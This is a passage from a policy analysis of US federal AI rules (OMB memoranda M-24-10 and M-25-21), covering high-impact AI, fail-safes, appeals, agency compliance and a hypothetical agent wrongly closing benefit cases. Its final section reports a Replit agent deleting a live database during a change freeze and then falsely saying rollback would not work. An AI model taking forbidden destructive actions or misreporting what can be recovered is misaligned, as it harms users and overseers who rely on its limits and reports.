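- Preserve material that investigators, regulators or courts may need.
- Find the root cause of any shutdown.
- Set criteria for putting a corrected system back into use.

Manage 4.1 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework puts appeal, override, recovery and change management into one monitoring plan, whereas the binding federal rules divide them between the AI memoranda and the security controls. But NIST describes the playbook's suggestions as voluntary and is revising the framework. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), issued by President Biden's budget director (Young, 2024), encouraged agencies to draw on the framework. The matching passage of M-25-21 doesn't mention it.

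The framework also lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate. As Friedler and Selbst note, an organization with a high tolerance could follow it while doing very little. The memoranda are stricter because they specify which effects on people an agency has to take seriously.

### Which AI counts as high-impact?

M-25-21's rules on oversight, fail-safes and appeals apply only to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these:

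- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including valuable property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

Most borderline cases will depend on the phrase "a principal basis", which Vought doesn't define. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, so AI could qualify even if a caseworker also reads the file. Vought adds that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an agency can't take it out of the category just by having an employee approve each result. But AI isn't high-impact merely because it plays some part in a serious decision, since its output may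 carry little weight.

Three tools that the benefits agency might use show where the line could fall:

- A model reads pay slips and enters each household's income. It is probably high-impact, because a wrong income leads directly to a wrong finding.
- A model gives each case a fraud score, and a caseworker decides whether to suspend payment. It is probably high-impact if caseworkers usually follow the score. The agency has a better argument against this if the score only determines which files they read first.
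- A model sorts incoming mail by type of form. It is probably not high-impact, unless misfiled forms regularly cause people to lose benefits.

M-25-21 also lists fifteen groups of purposes for which OMB presumes AI to be high-impact. They include deciding whether people get or keep federal benefits, detecting fraud against government services, and setting penalties in benefit programs. The list also covers hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal of federal employees, and law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects, forecasting crime and matching faces. An official who concludes that a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact must document that conclusion and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it.

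This presumption is narrower than the one in M-24-10, which applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The M-25-21 presumption applies when AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so officials must first decide whether it does, which is the hardest question. An AI tool that strongly influenced a listed decision without being a principal basis for it could have met the old test but not the new one. Friedler and Selbst say the two memoranda cover largely the same range of AI. That seems right for most subjects, but they also found that OMB had removed voting infrastructure and many education uses from the list. Those uses can still qualify under the general definition.

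Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could rebut the presumption, using a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets another appropriate official rebut it. The agency must still publish a summary of each such determination where the law allows.

### Automation that the memoranda leave out

Both memoranda exclude robotic process automation (software that repeats clerical steps) and any other system that follows only human-written rules. They would therefore not cover the eligibility program that marked 8,000 people ineligible because of a mistyped income limit, even though an AI model that did the same thing would almost certainly be high-impact.

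Public commenters on the draft of M-24-10 asked OMB to include automated decision systems in general, but OMB chose not to. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB's response to the comments, explains that such systems don't always use AI and that OMB kept to the definition in the statute that ordered the memorandum.

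Friedler and Selbst note, however, that the definition of AI includes basic statistical models such as logistic regression, which the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' health risks. The memoranda also apply to functions that rely on AI. If a model reads a pay slip and a rule-based program compares the result with the income limit, the comparison probably falls within M-25-21 too.

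### What changed between 2024 and 2025

M-24-10 divided the AI it covered into "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses and required extra protections for rights-impacting uses. M-25-21 merges the two into a single high-impact category. Its clauses on oversight and appeals compare with those in M-24-10 as follows.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions AI may not take alone | Agencies had to identify them | No such duty, but oversight must be "suitable" |
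| Fail-safe | Mandatory when a person couldn't practicably step in at once | Mandatory when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Mandatory for rights-impacting AI | No such duty |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Mandatory for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Mandatory for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Mandatory for all high-impact AI when appropriate |
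| Gradual release of new features | Recommended where possible | Not mentioned |
| Human review of the AI system | At least once a year | Periodically, where feasible |

#### Fail-safes

The fail-safe clauses in M-24-10 and M-25-21 differ only in their opening condition. M-24-10 required a fail-safe when immediate human intervention wasn't practicable, while M-25-21 requires one when the fail-safe itself is practicable and consistent with what the agency already does.

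Suppose the benefits agency lets an AI model close cases overnight, when nobody is on duty. M-24-10 would have required a fail-safe, such as a rule that halts the run after an unusual number of closures. Under M-25-21, the agency could argue that adding such a rule would be inconsistent with its practices because none of its existing systems have one. That reading would make the requirement weakest in the agencies that most need it. The text also allows a reading that might be better, in which a fail-safe must not conflict with established procedures.

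Unlike M-24-10, M-25-21 can require a fail-safe even if a caseworker must approve each closure before it takes effect. This is useful if the caseworker approves hundreds of closures a day and seldom looks closely.

Vought's footnote to the clause gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where requiring human approval would be impracticable. This leaves the clause's meaning unsettled, because the example shows when human intervention is impracticable, which was the test in M-24-10, rather than when a fail-safe is impracticable. Neither memorandum's list of definitions includes "fail-safe".

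#### Human oversight

M-24-10 required each agency to identify the decisions and actions its AI could not take without additional human oversight. The benefits agency might have let a model send reminder letters by itself but not close a case. Staff could then have enforced those limits through the model's permissions or through the optional security control that requires two people to approve an action.

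M-25-21 requires oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", but it doesn't require a list. An agency could comply by having a manager look at weekly statistics, if it can show that this suits the use. An auditor would find it harder to prove that oversight was unsuitable than to notice that a list was missing.

Both memoranda require training for AI operators. M-24-10 mentions automation bias, the tendency to favor a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. M-25-21 doesn't use the term, but it would be hard to train people to "interpret and act on" AI output without covering the problem.

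#### Notice and opt-out

Under M-24-10, an agency had to tell people when its use of rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. It also had to explain how to contact the agency and, where applicable, how to appeal. M-25-21 has no equivalent notice requirement. The agency must still send any notice that other laws require, as OMB emphasized when it issued M-24-10, but a standard letter ending someone's benefits might not reveal that AI was involved. The recipient may then not know to challenge an AI error, such as a misread pay slip.

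M-24-10 let people opt out of AI in favor of a human alternative where practicable. Agencies didn't have to offer the opt-out for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct criminal investigations. A chief AI officer could also waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency. M-25-21 retains an opt-out only for people who take part in pilots. Agencies must offer it, with enough notice for an informed choice, only "when possible".

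#### Human review and appeal

M-25-21 requires agencies to give people affected by an AI-enabled decision access to prompt human review and a chance to appeal any harm it does them, but only "when appropriate". An agency that already handles appeals, such as those over denied benefits, may extend that process to decisions made with AI. The process should not place unnecessary burdens on the individual. The clause sets no deadline and doesn't require the agency to keep paying benefits during an appeal, although the law governing a particular program may.

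The appeal clause in M-25-21 is wider than the 2024 clause in M-24-10 because it covers safety as well as rights, but narrower because it has no fallback when an agency decides that an appeal isn't appropriate. Under M-24-10, an agency that couldn't offer an appeal for legal or practical reasons had to create some other form of human oversight.

#### Gradual release

M-24-10 also advised agencies to introduce new or updated AI features in stages. This can greatly reduce how much an agency later has to undo. Suppose a new model wrongly closes 5% of the cases it handles:

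All at once: 100,000 cases × 5% = 5,000 wrong closures

First stage only: 2,000 cases × 5% = 100 wrong closures

The advice to release AI in stages was never binding, since Young wrote that agencies "should" follow it where possible. M-25-21 drops the advice but still requires testing before deployment, which might catch the same faults. Staged release mainly helps catch faults that appear only on live cases.

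### When an agency must stop using AI

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI met the minimum practices. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality, a duty with few qualifications.

It applies even to AI that works well. If the benefits agency's model reads pay slips perfectly but nobody has completed the required impact assessment, the agency has to stop using it. Separately, an agency must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that doesn't perform at an appropriate level, and must stop using it if the agency can't properly reduce the risk. Vought doesn't define an appropriate level or set a deadline for stopping. Young's memorandum was a little more urgent, requiring agencies to stop "as soon as is practicable" when the risks were too high and mitigation didn't help enough.

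The word "safely" is undefined too, but it presumably means that people should not lose a service because the AI is off. If the model reads 500 pay slips each business day and a caseworker needs three minutes to enter one by hand, switching it off creates this much work:

500 pay slips × 3 minutes = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours a day

The agency would need about three extra full-time employees. Without them, managers will be reluctant to turn the model off, even when they clearly have a duty to do so. NIST suggests planning for a backup system, which addresses this problem, but M-25-21 doesn't explicitly require one.

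One commenter on the 2024 draft doubted that OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using AI. In response, OMB cited two AI statutes and its long-standing power over federal information technology. Other commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in advance, so an agency that fails to stop when required faces no automatic penalty.

The duty also doesn't connect AI oversight with the recovery plans described earlier. Young told agencies to enforce the minimum practices through existing processes where possible, such as the authorization to operate. Vought treats acceptance of AI risk as a separate process and wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to handle it. One official may therefore accept the risk of a model while another accepts the risk of the database it changes. M-25-21 tells officials to coordinate, but it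 doesn't specifically require either official to check that staff could restore the database after shutting the model down.

### How an agency can avoid the requirements

An agency can avoid some or all of the minimum practices for high-impact AI through a waiver or a pilot.

A chief AI officer can waive one or more practices for a specific application. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system and its context, that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. For example, an emergency service might seek a waiver if an appeals step would delay rescues. The officer can't delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The officer must also certify each year that the waiver is still valid and reassess it after significant changes. The agency must publish a summary where the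 law allows. OMB introduced the annual certification and public summaries in 2024, after commenters objected that chief AI officers would have too much discretion.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in or out. M-24-10 had a much narrower exemption, which covered evaluating products the agency wasn't otherwise using and testing in controlled conditions.

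M-25-21 doesn't set a numerical threshold for "limited". A six-month pilot in one office might handle 2,000 real cases. If the AI wrongly closed 3% of them, 60 people would lose benefits. M-25-21 wouldn't guarantee them a human review, but they would keep any appeal that the benefit program's own law provides.

Qualifiers such as "practicable" may matter more than either exemption. An officer who waives the fail-safe requirement must write a justification, notify OMB and publish a summary. An agency can decide that a fail-safe isn't practicable without taking any of those steps, although it must document how it implemented the practices. An agency that wants to avoid attention therefore has little reason to ask for a waiver.

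Intelligence agencies don't need any of these routes, because Vought encourages them to adopt the minimum practices but doesn't require it.

### Correcting one case or all of them

An appeal corrects the decision of the person who brings it. Suppose the benefits agency uses a high-impact model to detect fraud, and an update makes the model treat a recent change of address as a sign of fraud. Over two weeks, the agency wrongly suspends payments to 400 people. Sixty of them appeal and win:

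400 wrong suspensions − 60 successful appeals = 340 still in place

By then the agency should know that the model is faulty, and M-25-21 requires it to fix the model or shut it off. But shutting it off prevents only new suspensions. The memorandum doesn't explicitly require the agency to find the other 340 people, restore their benefits and pay what it owes them.

The strongest textual argument for such a duty comes from the monitoring clause, which requires agencies to look for adverse impacts and "implement appropriate mitigations". Reopening every affected case would be an obvious mitigation. However, the clause is about impacts on the performance and security of the AI functionality, including any that may violate privacy or civil rights law, so an agency could reasonably decide that correcting the model is enough. The appeals clause has "remedies" in its heading, but it guarantees a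 review and a chance to appeal without specifying what the agency owes a person who wins.

This gap existed before 2025. Young's examples of mitigation were updating the AI and adding manual safeguards such as stricter human intervention, both of which protect future cases. Her notice requirement would have helped more of the 400 people to appeal, but each would still have had to appeal individually. Neither memorandum's minimum practices require agencies to keep the previous version of a model, so an agency has to rely on the configuration controls or its vendor contract to restore the version that worked.

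Other rules may fill part of the gap. The privacy control SI-18, described earlier, could oblige the agency to correct the false fraud flags but not to send the missing payments. M-25-21 itself encourages agencies to develop ways, where possible, to trace what an AI system did. A log showing which version of the model flagged each person would let staff list all 400 cases in minutes. Without one, they might have to review every suspension from those two weeks.

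Canada's government deals with reversibility more directly than the OMB memoranda, neither of which requires an impact assessment to cover it. Canadian departments complete a questionnaire before using an automated decision system, and Friedler and Selbst note that one question is how reversible the decision would be. The answers produce a risk score, with stricter requirements for higher scores, including for human oversight. A US agency could add the question voluntarily, and would probably find that suspending a payment for a day is much easier to put right than evicting a family from public housing.

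### Why the rules became lighter

Vought argues that excessive restrictions keep agencies from using AI that would improve public services and save money. He tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and wants risk management limited to the fewest rules needed for responsible use, written so that staff can understand and apply them. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump was blunter about AI policy in general, accusing his predecessor of an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

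The argument is somewhat persuasive, particularly for the opt-out. If 10,000 people apply for a benefit, 10% opt out, and each of their applications takes an extra half hour to process by hand, the agency needs another 500 hours of staff time. It must also keep enough people trained in a process that most applicants no longer use. A notice costs much less, since the agency usually has to send a letter about the decision already and could add a sentence about AI.

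Friedler and Selbst credit the Trump administration with keeping much of M-24-10 in M-25-21, including its basic structure and the duty to stop using non-compliant AI. Friedler isn't a neutral observer, since she contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House. Their main criticism relevant to appeals is that removing notice and opt-out seems to indicate a shift away from individual rights and redress. M-25-21 focuses instead on managing the risk of each AI system, which an agency can do competently without a person ever learning that AI affected their case.

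Friedler and Selbst are more cautious about the other cuts. M-25-21 has about 9,700 words and M-24-10 about 14,700, so OMB may have cut some text just to shorten the memorandum. For example, M-24-10 repeated the duty to stop using AI in its section on discrimination. Friedler and Selbst can't tell whether OMB removed the repetition to weaken the protection or because the general duty already covered it.

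The administration's preference for fewer burdens is a more likely reason for the new fail-safe clause than brevity, although Vought doesn't explain this particular change. OMB could have kept the old condition in a few words, but it substituted a different one and added the reference to existing agency practices.

M-25-21 allows agencies to do more than it requires. Vought describes the minimum practices as "an initial baseline" and encourages agencies to develop their own. The benefits agency could therefore keep, as internal policy, the 2024 notice, the list of actions AI may not take alone, and the gradual release of new features. It could also require staff to recheck every affected case whenever an appeal reveals a fault in the model.

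## Are agencies carrying out the AI memorandum?

Agencies are only partly carrying out the memorandum. They had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it, but several large departments had published no update after that date. In the combined federal inventory for 2025, agencies list 445 high-impact uses of AI. They report an established fail-safe for 37 of them and an established appeal process for 16. Most of the other entries are blank, which could mean that the agency has no safeguard, has one but didn't report it, or didn't have to answer.

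### What agencies report

Most agencies must list their uses of AI every year, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 41 agencies, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's data file. Three departments account for 384 of the 445 high-impact uses: Veterans Affairs (VA) with 215, Justice with 114 and Homeland Security (DHS) with 55. Health and Human Services lists the most uses of any agency, 447, but calls only two high-impact.

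OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) includes nine questions about managing the risks of high-impact AI. One is whether the use has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", and another is about an established appeal process. None covers who can override the AI or whether staff could reverse what it has already done. The table gives the answers to the eight questions counted in the register.

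| Practice | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Consultation with users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

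Some of the blanks are legitimate, because agencies have to answer these questions only for fully deployed high-impact AI, not for pilots or tools in development. But *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of the same inventory by the think tank Brookings, found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses also lacked some of the required information.

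The combined file also appears to predate an update from VA, which answered all nine questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses around the April deadline. If the fail-safe question was previously blank for all 90, the update would reduce the number of blank answers to that question from 317 to 227.

Even a "yes" reveals little, because the questions on fail-safes and appeals are multiple choice and an agency doesn't have to describe what its fail-safe does or how long an appeal takes. Nobody outside the agency audits the entries before publication, and Brookings notes that some offices are unsure what to report.

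The inventory also gives little detail about common commercial tools. OMB lets agencies report twenty kinds of use collectively, including generating code and managing security controls, unless the use is high-impact. An AI tool that helps change the settings of federal systems might therefore appear only as a line on a standard list.

### What happened at the deadline

In April, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The replies and updated inventories in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* show a mixture of compliance, unfinished work and relabeling:

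- The Labor Department said it had implemented every practice. It lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and that nobody had completed an independent review.
- The State Department had met some of the requirements for its two remaining high-impact uses but gave no information about an appeal process for either.
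- The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements.
- Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and DHS had posted no update.

Some agencies paused or ended particular uses of AI. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had "paused or discontinued" any use that didn't meet the requirements, and NASA said it had removed such uses. VA moved four high-impact uses back to development or retired them, and the State Department retired a pilot.

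DHS didn't publish its update until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had retired three high-impact tools since January. One was "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2019 to rate how likely a person was to evade immigration authorities. The other two screened résumés and helped the Coast Guard spot people in the water. It is unclear whether the memorandum caused any of these retirements, since an agency may also drop a tool because it works badly or costs too much.

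DHS also moved an ICE license plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. Because of the exemption for pilots, this change could remove most of the requirements while the tool stays in use. ICE deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, which had all read "in progress".

The Transportation Security Administration, part of DHS, started using a screening tool called "Answer Engine" in June. It classed the tool as high-impact but marked the appeal process "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained. If he is right, the tool seems to need an appeal process.

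### Few waivers, and one odd one

FedScoop found almost no published waivers in April. The Energy Department had one, which excused a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

Waivers may become more common at DHS. A directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Bowman objected that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire.

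The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so DHS can't use it to avoid M-25-21's conditions for waivers. The new waiver power matters more for protections that DHS adopted beyond those in the memorandum, because they exist only as department policy.

### How agencies narrow the category

An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a use isn't high-impact. The 2025 inventory has 110 entries that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, about one for every four on the high-impact list. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many agencies justified this by concluding that the AI wasn't a "principal basis" for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow".

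Agencies have kept most of the classifications they made under an earlier administration's rules, but the exceptions include some serious uses. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were classified as high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 include nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, some of which help FBI offices sort threats. Eight uses that agencies had not flagged in 2024 became high-impact in 2025.

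DHS gave a reason for some downgrades but not others. It said a visa database with facial recognition was only an advanced search function. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a tool that checks travelers' identities without explaining why, and erased what it had reported about the tool's safeguards. FedScoop reported in January that DHS also classed ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, as not high-impact because it produces only standardized address data. That reasoning is weaker if officers rely on an address to decide whose home to visit.

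Other downgrades are easier to defend. In April, the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two general-purpose Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An assistant that drafts emails probably doesn't determine anyone's rights. But the same product could be high-impact if a doctor relied on it to choose a treatment, so agencies have to look at how staff use it. According to FedScoop, VA's inspector general found in June that staff were using AI chat tools in high-impact ways without sufficient risk management, and that VA leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced their oversight.

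### AI in federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has gone further than most agencies in explaining which uses of AI don't count as high-impact. Its August 2026 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, assesses common hiring tools and concludes that AI generally isn't high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, support the evaluation of applicants, check files before an offer or analyze hiring statistics.

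OPM argues that AI usually isn't a principal basis for a hiring decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. It says these steps "supply the decision's own justification" (quoted in Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). But OPM accepts that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool.

This is a reasonable test if officials really do the review. Suppose that 400 people apply for a job, an AI tool recommends 20, and an official carefully reads only those 20 files:

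400 applicants − 20 files reviewed = 380 rejections without independent review

The official may have an independent justification for choosing among the 20, but the AI was probably the main basis for rejecting the other 380. By OPM's reasoning, that use of AI should remain high-impact. An agency that remembers only the memo's general conclusion could easily miss this.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the memo's clear instructions but told Alder that its treatment of applicant evaluations was the "most striking example" of a wider problem. A summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job even if a person makes the final choice.

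OPM argued for the memo on the grounds that agencies had been too cautious. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, it noted that federal hiring takes 87 days on average. OPM also reminded agencies that they may still use high-impact AI and supplied a sample waiver justification. Within days of the memo, Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* that the government was about to use AI in interviews for some applicants.

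### What auditors found

Audits show that some agencies have trouble even identifying their high-impact AI. The Agriculture Department's inspector general selected eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and found that the department had not performed or documented the required review for them (USDA OIG, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, 2026). The inspector general also concluded that the department had missed the April deadline and couldn't verify its inventory because it relied entirely on annual reports from the people responsible for each tool.

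The same inspection found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses went live without authorization to operate. This weakens recovery as well as AI oversight, because the authorization review covers a system's recovery controls. The department agreed to fix the problems and set deadlines through the end of December 2026.

The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact AI. Its inspector general disagreed, citing a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the agency's inventory. According to Bracken (2026), *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, managers replied that the pilot didn't qualify even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. Fraud detection is on M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact purposes, so the managers at least needed to document their reasons. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses but agreed to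 create one.

Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff said they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI, but the Treasury's tax inspector general found no testing documents for four of five uses, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). The IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI by November 2026, seven months after the April deadline. M-25-21 required the agency to stop using any of that AI that still lacked an assessment at the deadline, unless it had a waiver.

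The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, was more favorable to DHS in February. It found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But an entry can be complete even when no safeguard is ready, as the "in progress" answers for ICE's license plate tool showed.

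### Who will check the AI's work?

Some officials doubt that they have enough staff time for human oversight. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

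Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only if they had "minimal privileges, minimal role" and the agency had a good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks and monitored them continuously. He also wanted a strong "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between internal and outside systems, and said his department had one. These precautions are sensible, but the inspector general's findings five months earlier suggest that the department was far from meeting the risk management condition. Network defenses also do little to stop an agent from entering a wrong value in a record it has permission to change.

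Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to CBP's chief information officer, took the opposite view at the same event. He favored keeping humans in the loop and warned that AI already poses a threat to security. He compared deploying it to giving a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". This is a good argument against blaming the software when something goes wrong, but agencies would still need staff to review the software's work.

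M-25-21 doesn't exempt agencies that are short of staff. An office could adopt Rojas's approach for AI that isn't high-impact. For high-impact AI outside a pilot, an office that can't spare a reviewer would have to show that another form of oversight is suitable, get a waiver, or stop using the AI.

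## Where do the rules fall short when an AI agent acts?

The rules fall short mainly when an AI agent makes wrong changes that it has permission to make. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal, with limited human direction. None of the rules described so far requires an agency to be able to reverse an agent's changes while keeping correct work that people did in the same period. A careful agency could probably do this with its existing controls, but an agency that can't may still be compliant.

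### 3,600 closed cases

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier examples uses an AI agent to find and close duplicate cases. The agent has its own account, with permission to read and close cases in a moderate-impact database. One morning it starts treating any two households at the same street address as duplicates, so it closes the cases of families who live in different apartments in one building. It continues from 9:00 until a supervisor notices at 15:00:

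600 cases an hour × 6 hours = 3,600 wrong closures

During the same six hours, caseworkers make 2,000 correct entries in the database, such as new addresses and approved payments.

The latest backup is from midnight. Restoring it would remove all the wrong closures, but it would also erase the 2,000 correct entries. If each entry takes three minutes to make again, the agency faces this much extra work:

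2,000 entries × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours

The alternative is to reverse only the agent's entries. To do this, staff need a log that marks those entries and must know each case's previous status. They can't set all 3,600 cases to "active", because some were suspended or waiting for a hearing when the agent closed them.

Neither method undoes effects outside the agency. Suppose a separate program sends letters about closed cases at noon and at 17:00. By noon the agent has closed 1,800 cases, so 1,800 households will get a letter saying their benefits have ended. Another program sends the day's payments at 14:00 and skips any household whose case is closed. Correcting the database later won't recall the letters or send the missed payments.

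Restoring the backup could cause a new error. If the 14:00 payments included 300 that caseworkers had approved that morning, the restored database would have no record of them. Once staff re-entered the approvals, the agency could pay those 300 households twice.

### Who approved the agent?

The agent is almost certainly high-impact AI under M-25-21, because closing a case ends a household's benefits. So someone in the benefits program has to sign an AI impact assessment before the agent goes live. A different official may sign the database's authorization to operate, because accepting AI risk and authorizing a system are separate processes.

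The impact assessment doesn't have to explain how staff would reverse the agent's actions. The database's security plan must cover recovery, but it may have been written with a failed disk in mind. Both officials could do their jobs properly without either asking how the agency would reopen 3,600 cases.

Under M-25-21, agencies had to update their cybersecurity policies where necessary by the end of December 2025. The memorandum's examples include system authorizations and continuous monitoring for AI. Agencies could have used that update to connect the two processes through a joint review of any agent that can change records, but the memorandum didn't require one.

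M-25-21 also covers only the part of a system that uses AI. When the supervisor switches the agent off at 15:00, the agency has dealt with the AI function, but the letter program, which uses no AI, is still running. Unless someone thinks to pause it, it will send another 1,800 letters at 17:00 about the cases that the agent closed after noon. An agency that has used the letter program for twenty years is unlikely to have classified it as relying on AI, although one could argue that it did rely on AI that day because an agent supplied its list of closed cases.

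### Who could have stopped it sooner?

The controls most likely to have limited the damage are dual authorization (AC-3(2)), a safe mode (CP-12) and fail-safe procedures (SI-17). All three are optional, so the agency may never have considered them.

M-25-21 requires a fail-safe for high-impact AI, subject to the two qualifications discussed earlier. A fail-safe is easily practicable here. The agent closes ten cases a minute, so a rule that pauses it after 100 closures would have stopped it at 9:10. But the agency could argue that such a limit is inconsistent with its existing practices.

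The damage also depends on how long an error goes unnoticed:

Wrong changes = changes per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

No baseline control limits the number of hours. AU-6 requires agencies to review their logs for unusual activity, but each agency decides how often. If staff review the logs once a week and nobody complains sooner, an agent working eight hours a day could close 24,000 cases before anyone looks:

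600 cases × 8 hours × 5 days = 24,000

AC-2(12) requires agencies to monitor accounts for atypical use, which could catch an agent that suddenly closes far more cases than usual. But it applies only to high-impact systems, according to the baselines listed on myctrl.tools. M-25-21 requires ongoing monitoring of high-impact AI, with periodic human review where feasible, but doesn't specify an interval.

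People make the same kinds of mistakes. A caseworker who misunderstood the rule on duplicates and closed one case every three minutes would close 120 in six hours. The agent closes 30 times as many in that time, so a review schedule that works for caseworkers may be much too slow for it.

### Was this a "failure"?

CP-10 and Circular A-130 require system recovery after a disruption, compromise or failure. In this case the database stayed online, nobody broke in, and the agent used its own valid credentials. Whether there was a failure may depend on what staff told the agent to do.

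If staff told the agent to close cases that share an address, it correctly followed a bad instruction. If they told it to close duplicates and it decided that a shared address was enough, it malfunctioned, and "failure" seems the right word. The two cases are often hard to tell apart because people instruct agents in ordinary language and leave the details to them. It would be odd for the agency's duty to recover its records to depend on how someone worded the instruction.

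Even if the duty applies, the agency could comply by restoring the midnight backup and losing the 2,000 correct entries. The privacy control SI-18 could also require the agency to correct the 3,600 records, but it doesn't require a method that preserves the caseworkers' work.

### An agent that manages computers

The agency's IT department might use a different agent to install updates, adjust settings and delete unneeded storage. This agent may fall outside the high-impact category, even though it could do more damage than the agent that closes cases.

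A command to delete an unused disk doesn't seem to have a serious effect on anyone's rights, safety or access to services. M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact purposes doesn't include general system administration either. The nearest entries cover the safety-critical functions of infrastructure and control of access to systems that people use to get benefits.

If the agent mistakenly deletes the disk that holds the benefits database, every household in the program could lose access to a critical service. Vought tells agencies to consider an AI tool's potential risks as well as its specific output, which supports classifying such an agent as high-impact. But an official who considers only the agent's routine work could reasonably decide that it is not high-impact. The memorandum's requirements for a fail-safe, human oversight and monitoring would then not apply, and the agency would have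 to rely on the security controls.

### Agents that deleted real data

All the documented incidents below involved agents that wrote software, managed computers or handled files. None of them happened at a federal agency.

The best-known case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts in an essay on what happens after AI goes wrong.

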